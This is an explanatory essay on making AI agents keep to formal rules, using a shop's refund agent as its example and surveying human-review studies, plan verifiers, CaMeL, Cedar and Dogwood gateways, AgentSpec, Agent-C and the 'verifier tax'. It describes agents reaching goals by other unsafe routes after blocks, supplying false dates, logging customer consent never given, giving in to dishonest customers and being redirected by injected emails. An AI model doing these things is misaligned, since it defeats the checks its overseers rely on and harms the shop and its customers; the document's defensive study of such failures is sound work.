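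None of this requires a planner to choose the plan. The shop could let the model write the plan and have a validator check it against a domain file that people had reviewed, as in LLM-Modulo. It would need a planner only for questions about all possible plans, such as whether the agent could ever refund a large item without an approval. A company that schedules thousands of deliveries has a stronger reason to let a planner do the search, because planners need little computing power. The planners that Corrêa and colleagues tested typically needed seconds on a single processor core for the tasks they solved, while the models needed clusters of specialised chips.

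The record is useful only if someone other than the model confirms that the translation is correct. If a model misreads "get a manager's approval first", writes a domain file without the rule and then plans a refund, the plan will be consistent with the file. An auditor would find a complete record of a valid plan, even though the refund was paid without approval.

### Cheap formal text

Language models have made formal text faster and cheaper to write. On block-stacking problems, Musumeci and colleagues' system took 8.9 seconds, compared with 325 seconds for the earlier system NL2Plan, and cost about a nineteenth as much. AI agents now also write computer-checked versions of long mathematical proofs. A domain file for a refund agent is far shorter than those, so cost is no longer a good reason for the shop to avoid one.

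However, mathematicians have an advantage over the shop. Fermat's Last Theorem fits in one sentence: no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ if n is greater than 2. An expert can compare the formal statement and its definitions with that sentence, and a program checks the rest. If an agent misstates an intermediate result, the program will accept the proof only if the theorem still follows. In the shop's domain file, by contrast, every precondition is part of the statement. No other line depends on the approval rule, so if the rule is missing, the file still works and no program would report an error.

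But formalisation can reveal mistakes in the original. People who formalise published proofs often find errors, mostly minor ones. A model that translates the shop's instructions could likewise reveal gaps, such as approvals by phone, if it asked the owner about them instead of guessing.

The shop's old cases could also partly substitute for a reference file. A program could compare the new domain file with last year's refunds and list every case where the file permits a refund that a manager refused, or forbids one that a manager allowed. This would expose a missing approval rule if managers had refused any large refunds. It would miss rules for situations that didn't arise that year. Someone who knows the business would still have to decide whether the file or the manager was wrong in each disagreement.

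## Whether people can check a formal text

If a model drops the approval rule while translating the shop's instructions, no program will report the omission, so the shop depends on a person to notice it. Many researchers assume that people can do this, because a formula is short and every symbol in it has a defined meaning. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed that humans can interpret temporal-logic specifications. None included an experiment in which anyone except the paper's own authors tried to interpret a specification, and only three cited any social science to support the claim.

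### Judging rules for a grid game

Siu and colleagues then ran such an experiment with 62 adults, mostly from the general public but also from formal-methods research groups. They taught the participants a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team wins if it brings a flag home while avoiding the red players, who never move. The rules for the blue team were written in signal temporal logic, which adds numbers and time limits to the usual temporal operators. For example, `F[0,10] at-flag` means the agent is at the flag at some point in the first ten steps.

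For each map and rule, participants had to decide whether every plan the rule allowed would win. A rule was invalid if any allowed plan lost or if no plan could satisfy it, and participants had to say which. A manager reviewing the shop's domain file has a similar task, because she has to consider whether it allows any run she wouldn't want.

Participants each judged 30 cases and got 45% right on average, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would score about 33%, but half of the rules were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time could expect to score 50%.

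Participants were usually right about valid rules. When a rule allowed the blue team to lose, they missed the problem more often than they caught it. Siu and colleagues suspect that many people stopped checking once they had thought of one winning plan. A manager could make the same mistake with a domain file that lacks the approval rule if she imagines only an honest customer with a broken €60 toaster.

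Some participants might have had trouble only with the symbols, so the experiment presented rules in three formats: the raw formula, an indented English version with one condition per line, and a decision tree. Participants preferred the English version, but the format did not significantly affect their accuracy. The length of the rule didn't either, although even the longest had only 49 symbols.

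The 13 participants who were familiar with formal methods did somewhat better, but their scores varied widely. They were also very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The shop therefore couldn't rely on an expert's confidence that a formula is correct.

Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL*, tried to improve performance with active learning, a teaching method in which students work on a problem instead of only reading about it. Their 55 participants judged rules for a similar game, this time answering only "valid" or "invalid". One group just gave an answer. A second group first had to draw routes that obeyed the rule, either three winning routes before answering "valid" or one losing route before answering "invalid". A third group did the same, but a program rejected any route that broke the rule.

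The groups scored 62%, 66% and 67%, and the differences were not significant. The overall average of 65% ± 15% is less of an improvement on the earlier experiment's 45% than it appears, because people who guessed between the two possible answers would average 50%. Hurley and colleagues also excluded eight people who had given up, which may have raised the average. Drawing routes roughly doubled the time people spent, from 20 minutes to between 36 and 40.

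The routes people drew without feedback may explain why the exercise helped so little. When a rule was invalid, people who wrongly approved it were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed it. They understood the rule well enough to follow it, but they had looked for winning routes and missed the losing ones it allowed. One participant looked for losing routes instead, by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and wanted the red players to catch it. A reviewer of the refund rules could similarly ask how an agent that wanted to give money away could do so without breaking any of them.

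### Common misreadings of temporal logic

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied mistakes about temporal logic itself. Two of them had attended a research talk where the speaker made an error while introducing the logic, and neither he nor the audience noticed. The team tested 29 researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods, and university students who had just studied temporal logic.

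When participants translated formulas into English, students got 23% to 24% of their answers wrong and researchers got 15% wrong. When they wrote formulas from English sentences, students got 47% wrong and researchers got 28% wrong. This supports having a model write the formulas and people review them, though the reviewers would still misread many.

The most common writing error was to leave out "always". In the shop's rule, that would produce:

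```
large → O approved
```

Without the `G` in front, this formula applies only to the first step of a run. In the refund procedure that step is *verify*, which isn't a large refund, so the formula is true whatever the agent does later, and the bookkeeper's log would pass. A reviewer could easily miss the error, because people who read formulas often assume an "always" that isn't there.

People also often misread "until" (`U`). The formula `¬large U approved` requires an approval at some point, while the version with `W` does not, so a run with a single €12 refund and no approval would violate the `U` version. Half of the students in one year's survey read `U` as if it were `W`, as did nine of the eleven in the next.

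English keywords don't necessarily help. In one version of the course, students used a tool in which `after` means "at the next step". To say that a red light goes off after it has been on, some wrote `Red after (not Red)`, as they would in English. The tool accepted this but interpreted it as saying that the light is on now and off at the next step. Dijkstra predicted that familiar words would reassure readers who hadn't understood the program, and here they misled the writers too. The following year the course renamed the operator `next_state`, which seems to have helped.

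Participants did better when they judged whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. Greenman and colleagues found signs of a misconception in 82 of 728 such answers (11%), but these were yes-or-no questions, so some participants may have guessed correctly.

### Diagrams and written procedures

None of these experiments compared formal rules with an ordinary prose instruction. Siu and colleagues did use an English format, but it was a line-by-line transcription of the formula. Their results therefore count against the claim that formal rules are easy to check, but don't show that prose would be easier. People might read "keep away from the red players and fetch the flag" quickly and still predict the agent's behaviour badly. Testing them would also be hard, because someone would have to decide exactly which plans the sentence allows before marking their answers.

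Research on business processes comes closer to this comparison. Ottensooser, Fekete and colleagues (2012), in *Making Sense of Business Process Descriptions*, compared BPMN diagrams with written use cases, a format that lists numbered steps followed by the exceptions to each. The shop's procedure might look like this:

```
Main scenario
1    The agent verifies the customer.
2    The agent opens the order.
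3    The agent refunds the item.
4    The agent writes to the customer.
```

Extensions
3a   The refund is over €100 and has no approval.
3a1  The agent asks a manager, then returns to step 3.
3b   The manager refuses.
3b1  The agent continues at step 4.
```

The participants were 196 students in the Netherlands, Germany and Australia, some with training in process modelling and some without. The written version significantly improved both groups' understanding of a process, while the diagram helped only the trained group. Neither format was significantly better overall, and participants often did best with both.

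The shop's managers probably have no training in BPMN, so a numbered list is safer for them. It keeps some benefits of structure, since each step names who acts and each exception belongs to a particular step. But no program could determine what the list permits, because its sentences are ordinary English.

The better format also depends on the reader's task. *The influence of business process representation on performance of different task types* (Ritchi, Jans and colleagues, 2020) compared text with BPMN diagrams on the kinds of tasks auditors do. Diagrams were better for finding information, such as who takes part in a process, and partly better for making inferences, such as which paths lead to a cancelled order. Text was better for remembering a process. Among experts, it was also partly better for solving problems that require outside knowledge, such as identifying risks and suitable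 controls. An auditor might therefore use a diagram of the refund process to find every path to a payment, and a written version to think about how someone could abuse the process.

### Translating the rules back into English

A system can also hide the formulas from its users altogether. Lee, Porfirio and colleagues (2025) built *VeriPlan*, a planning assistant for everyday tasks such as scheduling a week's appointments. The user describes the task and its constraints in English. A language model, GPT-4, drafts a plan, translates the constraints into temporal logic, and then translates them back into English so the user can confirm or correct each one. A model checker, a program that searches every state a system can reach, tests the plan and lists any broken rules. If there are any, GPT-4 tries again, making up to three attempts in all.

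Twelve people used the full system and versions with some features removed. They rated the full system significantly higher than the language model alone for output quality, usefulness and satisfaction, but not for ease of use. Lee and colleagues didn't report whether the plans were actually better, so the ratings are evidence only of users' opinions. Seeing the rules in English seemed to matter. When the researchers removed the feature that let users correct the rules, five people gave up after at most two attempts because the system had misunderstood their constraints.

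The English version can also hide an error. One of the example rules that Lee and colleagues published states that a robot will keep cleaning until it finishes or its battery runs out. The formula beside it contains a stray "not":

```
G ( robotCleaning U ( cleaningComplete ∨ ¬robotBatteryDead ) )
```

This formula requires the robot to clean only until it has finished or its battery is *not* dead. A charged battery satisfies the condition immediately, so the robot doesn't have to clean at all. If a model translated the formula back into English, it might well produce the sensible sentence the author intended, and the user would confirm it. The shop could have the same problem with a faulty approval rule.

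### Judging cases instead of formulas

The best reply to the reader studies is that people can judge examples of what a formula permits instead of checking the formula itself. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* (Prasad, Austen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool called PICK that lets them do this. A language model first writes several candidate formulas from an English description. PICK then finds concrete cases that some candidates allow and others forbid. The user accepts or rejects each case, which gradually eliminates the candidates that don't fit.

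PICK requires formal candidates. To find a case that separates formula A from formula B, a program combines the automaton for A with the automaton for "not B" and searches for a run that both accept. If it finds none, it repeats the search with A and B swapped. If that also fails, the two formulas mean the same thing.

Suppose a model produces four versions of "For more than €100, get a manager's approval first":

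```
A   G ( large → O approved )                 any earlier approval is enough
B   G ( large → Y ( ¬large S approved ) )    each large refund needs a new approval
C   G ( large → F approved )                 the approval comes afterwards
D   large → O approved                       the rule applies only to the first step
```

PICK shows two cases per round. If the owner accepts a case, each candidate formula gets an upvote if it allows the case and a downvote if it forbids it. If she rejects a case, each candidate that allows it gets a downvote and the others get no vote, so a formula can't win just because she rejected everything. Two downvotes normally eliminate a candidate, and the winner needs at least one upvote. Every case below begins with *verify* and *look up*.

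| Round | What happens next | Owner's answer | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Approval, large refund | Accept | up | up | down | up |
| 1 | Approval, large refund, large refund | Reject | down | | | down |
| 2 | Large refund, approval | Reject | | | down | down |
| 2 | Approval, large refund, message, large refund | Reject | down | | | down |

After the first round, B is the only candidate without a downvote. The third case eliminates C and D, and the fourth eliminates A. The owner has chosen the stricter formula without reading any of the four formulas. She has also settled whether one approval can cover two refunds, which her instruction left open.

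None of the cases could reveal that B still lets an approval for one item cover another, because the formulas have no term for items. The cases also can't prompt users to consider whether Ana's phone call counts as an approval. PICK lets users add their own cases, but only in the vocabulary of the formulas, so someone still has to choose that vocabulary well.

### Results with PICK

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK on regular expressions (patterns that describe text such as valid dates) and access policies (rules for who may do what with which data). They recruited people online who had programming experience. In each experiment, one group of 50 chose directly from a list of candidates. Two more groups of 50 used PICK, one with the candidates visible and one with them hidden. An asterisk marks a statistically significant improvement over choosing from the list.

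| Problem | List only | PICK, candidates visible | PICK, candidates hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern: words made of *a* and *b* | 22% | 60%* | 72%* |
| Pattern: dates | 26% | 70%* | 66%* |
| Pattern: times | 62% | 66% | 84%* |
| Pattern: variable names | 50% | 58% | 58% |
| Policy: accounting documents | 40% | 66%* | 70%* |
| Policy: grading | 46% | 68%* | 66% |
| Policy: firewalls and servers | 46% | 60% | 64% |

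In the first problem, every second letter had to be a *b*. The most common wrong answer rejected words with an odd number of letters, such as *aba*. People rarely noticed this error when reading the pattern, but a single example could reveal it. Even among the 13 people in the list-only group who often worked with regular expressions, nobody solved both the first problem and the one about dates.

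The improvement on dates may reflect a general tendency among PICK users to reject every candidate, which was the right answer there because none of the candidates was correct. In the policy problems, which always included a correct candidate, PICK users were two to four times as likely as the list-only group to reject everything. For the shop owner, this mistake would still be better than choosing a subtly wrong formula, because she would know she had to try again, while a wrong formula might go unnoticed for months.

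For temporal logic, Prasad and colleagues took their candidate formulas from two earlier studies, one of them by Greenman and colleagues, in which trained people had written formulas. Fifty people who weren't expected to know temporal logic used PICK with the formulas hidden and reached the correct one in 56% of cases. The trained people had written a correct formula in 43% of cases in one study and 44% in the other.

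Most of that lead came from one of the three problems, in which a red light had to be on in exactly one state. Many trained people had written formulas that allowed the light to flash several times before going off for good. On the other two problems, the differences between the groups weren't significant. The comparison also favours PICK, because the trained people had to write a formula from scratch, while PICK always had the correct one among its candidates. The result still suggests that novices can choose a formula they couldn't have written. Those who chose correctly needed a median of 8 to 16 judgements per problem.

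In all these tests, the researchers gave participants a description and decided the correct answer themselves. A shop's owner would judge cases against her own wishes, which she knows better but may not have thought through. Prasad and colleagues compared PICK only with people choosing among formulas unaided, so nobody has yet shown that it works better than a clear prose rule with well-chosen examples.

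### Test cases and counterexamples for an auditor

A language model could generate such examples for a prose rule, and the shop should probably try it. But a program can confirm how a rule applies to each example, or show that no disagreement remains between two readings of it, only if the rule is formal. The auditor benefits from these checks even if she can't read the formula, as long as she can read the examples.

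The cases can also stay short when the rules are long. A case for an access policy consists of one person, one action and one document, even if the policy has five hundred lines. Without cases, an auditor would have to keep hundreds of rules in mind to know what such a policy allowed, which is much harder than anything the participants in the grid-game experiments had to do.

Machine-made cases also address the participants' main weakness, which was approving a rule once they had found a run that worked, because a program can search for runs that go wrong. Hurley and colleagues suggest that machines might show human examiners edge cases, meaning runs that obey a rule but violate its purpose. A planner can already do this for the shop's domain file, for example by exposing the loophole that a price-correction tool would open. A manager who would never have found that loophole by reading the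 file could see at once from the plan that she didn't want it.

The planner finds this run only because someone has defined a bad outcome, a large refund without approval. If nobody has defined a harm, such as a refund that is allowed but plainly unfair to the customer, a program can produce permitted runs but can't pick out the harmful ones. The manager would have to review a sample of the permitted runs, and she might still approve a bad one. Even with PICK, participants got between 16% and 42% of the problems in the table wrong.

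## Whether the agent keeps to the formal text

Even if a manager has checked that the shop's approval rule means exactly what she wants, the agent might still pay €140 without asking anyone. Whether it can do this depends on which program reads the rule and what that program controls.

| Where the shop puts the formal text | What happens when the model decides to pay €140 without approval |
|---|---|
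| In the prompt | The harness makes the payment |
| In a plan that a program checks and then carries out | Nothing, because the program makes only the calls in the plan |
| In a gateway between the agent and its tools | The gateway refuses the payment, and the model has to do something else |

### A verified plan in the prompt

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents follow a formal plan that they can read but don't have to obey. The agents handled airline bookings in τ²-bench. A language model first wrote a plan as a set of states connected by tool calls, with a condition on each branch. Dafny, a program verifier, then tried to prove that every call met the tool's requirements, that the plan couldn't get stuck, and that every path obeyed the airline's policy. In one example, Dafny rejected a plan that cancelled a reservation without checking whether the customer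 had already taken one of the flights, before the agent had called any tool. The model had eight retries to repair a rejected plan. If they all failed, the agent used the best partly verified version.

The agent saw the plan as a list of remaining steps but could call any tool. The table shows the share of 50 tasks it handled without breaking a rule, as He and colleagues added one component after another:

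| Setup | GPT-5.4-mini | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Policy in prose only | 64% | 58% |
| Formal plan, unverified | 74% | 54% |
| Formal plan, verified | 80% | 56% |
| Verified plan built from ready-made parts | 80% | 58% |
| The same, with a monitor that blocks calls | 100% | 100% |

Gemini 3 Flash broke the rules about as often with a verified plan as with no plan. GPT-5.4-mini improved from 74% to 80%, a difference of only three tasks. In a related test with GPT-5.4-mini, 65 of 68 plans built from ready-made parts passed verification, so most of its remaining violations probably happened because the agent departed from a sound plan. Nobody tested a plan written in ordinary prose, which might have guided the agent just as well.

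### Plans that a program carries out

In Meijer's design, the model can't depart from its verified workflow because an ordinary program executes the workflow. An email that the agent reads can't add a tool call, since the calls were already fixed.

A policy in this design can forbid data from flowing between a named source and a named destination. Meijer's example forbids any flow from the user's inbox into an email to an outside address, and an analysis tool searches the workflow for such a path. The shop could forbid any flow from the customer's message to the value that records an approval. The customer's story about Ana could then not have unlocked the payment.

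What the proof guarantees depends on its conditions. For the request to delete foo.txt and bar.txt, the obvious condition is that neither file exists afterwards, but a workflow that deletes every text file also satisfies it. That workflow failed verification only after Meijer added the condition that all files outside the requested pattern stay unchanged.

CaMeL, a 2025 defense against prompt injection, uses two language models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes how a privileged model writes the plan from the user's request alone, while a quarantined model reads untrusted data but has no tools. An interpreter carries out the plan, tracks where every value came from, and checks a policy before each tool call. A malicious email might still get the quarantined model to return the attacker's address, but the interpreter can refuse to send anything there because the address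 came from the email. CaMeL stopped nearly all the prompt injection attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark.

CaMeL treats the person making the request as trusted, and in the shop this is the customer. It would keep a hidden instruction in a product review from triggering a refund, but the shop would need a separate rule against false claims in the customer's complaint.

Planning first may also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls CaMeL's task performance "comparable", which doesn't rule out a real loss. Any loss should be greatest where the right next step depends on something the agent hasn't read yet. A refund plan can have separate branches for cheap and expensive items, but it will only have one for a customer who mentions that the coffee machine gave her an electric shock if somebody anticipated that case.

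Meijer acknowledged that nobody had formally measured how planning first affects an agent's success, though he expected it to help. Results from He and colleagues offer some support. An unverified plan raised the share of airline tasks completed without a violation from 34% to 44% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 28% to 32% for Gemini 3 Flash. But their system writes a new plan after every customer message, and the full system cost about four times as much per airline task with GPT-5.4-mini ($0.125 instead of $0.031). Replanning also weakens the protection, because the model that writes the new plan has read the customer's latest message.

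### Cedar judges one request

A gateway lets the model choose its steps and checks each call as it comes. AWS released the policy language Cedar as open source in 2023 to control who may do what in ordinary software (*Introducing Cedar, an open-source language for access control*, 2023). In March 2026, AWS announced that all customers could use Cedar to control agents (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

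A Cedar policy either permits or forbids a kind of request. Instruction 2, which allows refunds of up to €100, might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refund",
  resource
)
when { context.input.amount <= 100 };
```

`principal` is whoever makes the request, `action` is the tool, and `resource` is the gateway. Under AWS's rules for combining policies, the gateway refuses any request that no policy permits, one matching `forbid` overrides every `permit`, and the order of the policies doesn't matter. If this were the shop's only policy for refunds, the €140 payment would fail because nothing permits it.

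Cedar has no loops and no memory, so a policy gives the same result for the same request whatever happened before. This makes policies fast to evaluate and easy to analyse, but Cedar alone can't check whether a manager approved a refund earlier in the conversation.

AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes another use of the same policies. When an agent asks which tools it has, the gateway leaves out any that the policies would always forbid. The model then can't try to use those tools, so it doesn't have to recover from a refusal.

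### Dogwood adds the session's history

In the summer of 2026, AWS released Dogwood, an extension of Cedar whose conditions can refer to earlier calls. Every Cedar policy is also a valid Dogwood policy. Instruction 3 could take this form, if the shop's *ask approval* tool receives the item and the amount:

```
permit (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refund",
  resource
)
when temporal {
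  formerly within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"AskApproval"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      input.item: context.input.item,
      input.amount: context.input.amount,
      output.approved: true
    }
};
```

The gateway permits the refund if, in the past 24 hours, a manager approved the same amount for the same item.

Instruction 4 becomes a prohibition:

```
forbid (
  principal,
  action == AgentCore::Action::"Refund",
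  resource
)
when temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"Refund"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      input.item: context.input.item
    }
};
```

AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the history includes the request under consideration, so a rule that matched requests would block even the first refund. The rule therefore matches `response`, which exists only once a call has finished. If the agent sends two refund requests at the same moment, neither has a response yet, and both pass.

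InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* gives an AWS example of the same problem. An agent with a $5,000 limit sends three $2,000 transfers at once. A policy that adds up responses allows all three, while one that adds up requests refuses the third. The shop could likewise count refund requests and allow only one per item, though this might also block a retry after a failed payment.

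A larger gap remains because the history covers only one session and at most 24 hours. The software that calls the gateway supplies the session's identifier, so a new identifier starts an empty history. To catch a refund from an earlier session, the shop could make *look up* report whether the item has already been refunded, and permit a refund only after *look up* shows that it hasn't. AWS gives a policy of this kind for bank transfers, which allows a payment only to an account the agent has looked up within the past hour.

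Dogwood also can't yet make an agent do something later. A gateway can refuse a payment, but it can't make the agent write to the customer afterwards. According to InfoQ, AWS plans to add rules about what must eventually happen. He et al. handle such duties by checking that the plan includes the required follow-up and looking for unfinished duties when the agent tries to stop.

### From an English rule to a policy

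The shop's owner can describe a rule in English and have a language model draft the policy. According to AWS, the draft then goes through two automatic checks. First, a program compares it with the tools' definitions, which catches references to tools or arguments that don't exist. A second program, Cedar Analysis, then converts the policy into a mathematical formula and looks for logical errors.

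Cedar Analysis can prove that a policy never allows any request. In one of AWS's examples, the author meant to permit refunds for customers whose tier is Gold or Platinum, but the policy requires the tier to be both, which is impossible. Cedar Analysis can also find policies that allow everything and policies that conflict. In another example, one policy permits refunds below $100 for Gold customers, but a second forbids their refunds below $500, so the first has no effect. When someone edits a policy, the program reports whether the new version allows more requests, fewer, or the same ones.

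None of these checks compares the policy with what the owner meant. If the model writes 1,000 where she said 100, the policy still allows some refunds and refuses others, so there is no logical error to find. Comparing versions would help only if the shop already had a correct policy, because the comparison would then show that the new one allows more. AWS reports that the checks make the model's drafts significantly more accurate, but gives no figures.

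Default refusal makes some omissions safer than in a planning domain. If the model omits the policy that permits approved refunds, the gateway blocks every large refund and somebody soon complains. If it omits the prohibition on double refunds, or one condition in a permission, the agent can take actions it shouldn't, and the shop may not notice for months.

The analysis also doesn't cover temporal conditions, and InfoQ reports that this is why AWS made Dogwood a separate language. Instructions 3 and 4 both depend on history, so the shop can have a program analyse its €100 limit but not its rules about approvals and repeated refunds, where a mistake would cost more.

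### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, took an approach in which a rule also specifies what happens instead of the forbidden action. Each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. The shop might write:

```
rule @large_refund
trigger
    refund
check
    amount_over_100
    !approved_for_item
enforce
    invoke_action(ask_approval)
end
```

When the agent is about to pay more than €100 without approval, the software asks the manager. It could instead stop the agent, ask the user, or have the model reconsider. In the shop, asking the user would be a mistake because the user is the customer who wants the money.

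The rule looks simple because the difficult part is in `approved_for_item`, a Python function. Whoever writes that function decides what counts as an approval, and an auditor who read only the rule wouldn't know what they had decided.

Wang and colleagues tested AgentSpec on agents that run code, control a household robot or drive a car. AgentSpec stopped the household agent from completing any hazardous tasks, whereas without it the agent completed up to 79% of them in some categories. The share of safe tasks the agent completed also fell, from 58.6% to 54.3%. The rules flagged 333 of the code agent's programs, and on inspection the researchers judged 58 of them harmless. They had written the rules from descriptions of the risks they tested, so the rules would probably miss unfamiliar risks more often.

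Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model were less complete than the hand-written rules. In the household tests, 95.6% of what they flagged was hazardous, but they missed 29% of the hazards. They prevented traffic violations in five of eight driving scenarios, while the hand-written rules prevented them in all eight.

Two other teams later used AgentSpec as a baseline and got weaker results. Kamath et al. measured 84% conformance on retail tasks with the open model Qwen3-32B, and He et al. measured between 46.5% and 93% across four models and three benchmarks. Both teams wrote the AgentSpec rules themselves and were promoting their own systems. Kamath et al. argue that AgentSpec rules can't refer to the state of the tools, such as who placed an order. Even strict enforcement of a rule won't enforce a policy that depends on a fact the rule can't mention.

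### Agent-C

Agent-C, a system by Kamath and colleagues, can refer to that state. Before each tool call, it turns the rules and the log so far into a logical formula. A program called a solver then checks whether the run could still satisfy the rules after the proposed call, and Agent-C blocks the call if it could not.

With an open model, Agent-C checks the call while the model is still writing it. If the partial call breaks a rule, Agent-C goes back and has the model choose different words, for instance another tool's name. Companies such as OpenAI don't give outsiders enough access for this, so with their models Agent-C rejects the finished call and asks again. The small model Qwen3-8B completed 42.1% of retail tasks when Agent-C went back partway through the call and 36.5% when it asked again.

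As Agent-C raised GPT-5's conformance from 83.7% to 100%, the model's task success also rose, from 66.1% to 70.6%. The conformance figures combine 165 ordinary tasks with 34 in which a simulated customer tried to get something forbidden. On ordinary tasks alone, success rose from 71.0% to 73.6% in retail and from 38.0% to 42.8% for the airline, an average gain of about three points. The small open models gained far more than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5:

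| Model, ordinary retail tasks | Conformance, prompt only | Success, prompt only | Success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 23.5% | 11.3% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |

Kamath and colleagues count a task as a success only if the agent finishes it without breaking the rules. An agent that finishes a task by breaking a rule scores zero, and it gains a point if Agent-C gets it to finish the same task in a permitted way. Measured success can therefore rise even if the agent finishes no more tasks than before.

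Agent-C made the biggest difference when dishonest customers pressured the agent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in 5 of 17 retail cases with only the policy in its prompt, and in none with Agent-C. Agent-C also increased the average task time with Qwen3-32B from 333 seconds to 480.

The software that blocked the calls and the later audit used the same policy, so the 100% conformance score shows that the enforcement worked, but not whether the policy was missing any rules. He and colleagues, who also report 100% for their full system, found and corrected wrong and missing rules while auditing their results. They had needed only a few hours to write between 24 and 41 rules per benchmark.

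### The verifier tax

Blocking a bad action helps the customer only if the agent then finds a good one. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, studied this with a measure called the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes without breaking a rule:

```
safe success rate = (1/n) × Σ successᵢ × (1 − violationᵢ)
```

Here n is the number of runs, `success` is 1 if the database ends up in the right state, and `violation` is 1 if the agent broke at least one rule. The experiment ran two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks from τ-bench, for 2,970 runs in all. In one setup, the agent acted alone. In the others, it also had a planner and a verifier, which in the strictest version received the policy's safety rules. When the verifier rejected an action, the agent could revise it, but the third attempt went ahead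 even if the verifier rejected it.

According to Sah and colleagues, the verifier caught up to 94% of forbidden actions, yet safe success stayed below 5% in most settings because the agents reached their goals by other unsafe routes. This finding has become a standard warning about enforcement. The detailed results support a narrower conclusion:

| Model and tasks | Overall success, alone → strictest verifier | Safe success, alone → strictest verifier |
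|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% |

Safe success was almost zero before anyone added a verifier, so the verifier didn't cause the problem, but it did little to solve it. Agents with a planner and a verifier used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

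The verifier was the same small model as the agent, reading rules in prose rather than checking them formally, and it sometimes rejected permitted actions. The 94% figure probably covers only some kinds of violation, because the audit still found at least one violation in over 93% of GPT-OSS-20B's retail runs. Letting the third attempt through made little difference because it happened in only 28 runs.

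Agent-C had much better results with Qwen3-8B, which is about as small as GLM-4-9B. The two studies used different rules and audits, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. But the results suggest that blocking actions doesn't have to lead to low safe success, even with weak models. Sah and colleagues recommend replacing the model's judgement with programmed checks, and note that larger models may recover better.

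Enforcement can still reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. He et al. tested their full system on 43 long tasks with files, documents and a command line. Without enforcement, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of the tasks, but only 11.6% of all tasks without a violation. With the verified plan and the monitor, it completed 18.6%, all within the rules, so total completions fell by more than a third. On the airline tasks, where the agent could fall back on the plan after a refusal, the same system raised success without violations from 52% to 88%. All four models in these tests ran with little reasoning effort where that setting existed, which may have made a ready plan more useful.

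Software can also intervene before an agent reaches a dead end. Alamdari and colleagues built a monitor that estimates the risk of a later violation, for instance by sampling possible continuations of the run. It then changes the agent's input or replaces its next action. This significantly reduced violations and largely preserved task performance.

### How far to trust these figures

Dantas and colleagues searched six databases in May 2026 and included 38 studies. They judged the risk of bias to be high for 12 of them and low for only six. They then rated the evidence for the field's nine main claims using GRADE, a method from medicine. Seven claims received the lowest rating, "very low", meaning further studies will probably produce substantially different figures. The evidence for the verifier tax comes from a single study that nobody has replicated.

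The review also has weaknesses. One person did the original screening, although three authors later repeated it with good agreement, and the team didn't keep the records of the papers it excluded after reading them in full. The review came too early to include *Soteria*, whose comparisons cover newer models but use benchmark tasks with simulated customers and were run by the system's inventors. The claim that a program can block a forbidden call doesn't depend on these experiments, but estimates of how many tasks an agent will complete under such a program do, so a shop should measure completion on its own cases.

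### Facts that the agent reports

A run can satisfy every rule because the agent supplied a false fact. In one of AWS's examples, a policy forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order date. The policy reads that date from the tool call's arguments, which the model fills in. If the model sends a later date, the refund goes through unless the refund tool checks the date again. AWS nevertheless concludes that the gateway will refuse any refund after the 90 days.

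AWS explains that in its discount policy, the customer's tier comes from her sign-in token, which the model can't alter, while the order size comes from the model. To fix the problem, the shop should check whether each value in its rules comes from the model. The model can safely supply an amount, because the tool pays exactly the amount that the gateway checked. But a date, a reason or a manager's name needs a source outside the model.

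Agent-C has a similar gap. Some of its rules require the customer's consent, so Kamath and colleagues added a tool called `action_confirmed`, which records that the customer agreed. The agent itself calls this tool. If it calls the tool without asking the customer, the trace records consent the customer never gave, and the run still conforms to the rules.

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), which examined recorded attacks on agents, concludes that rules about history can't work without a trustworthy record of where data came from. Dogwood's documentation sets similar conditions. InfoQ reports that Dogwood's users need trusted timestamps, authenticated events and durable storage, and that the policies are meaningless without them. Dogwood's repository provides none of these, and its interpreter is only for testing.

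### Motives and visible reasoning

A reviewer also can't tell from a conforming trace why the agent conformed. One agent might ask for approval because it gives weight to the shop's instructions, and another because the gateway has refused everything else. Their logs could be identical, although the second agent would be more dangerous with a tool that the gateway doesn't cover. Refused calls are a clue, so an agent that responds to each refusal by trying again to get round the rule deserves a closer look, even though the gateway stopped every attempt that broke a rule.

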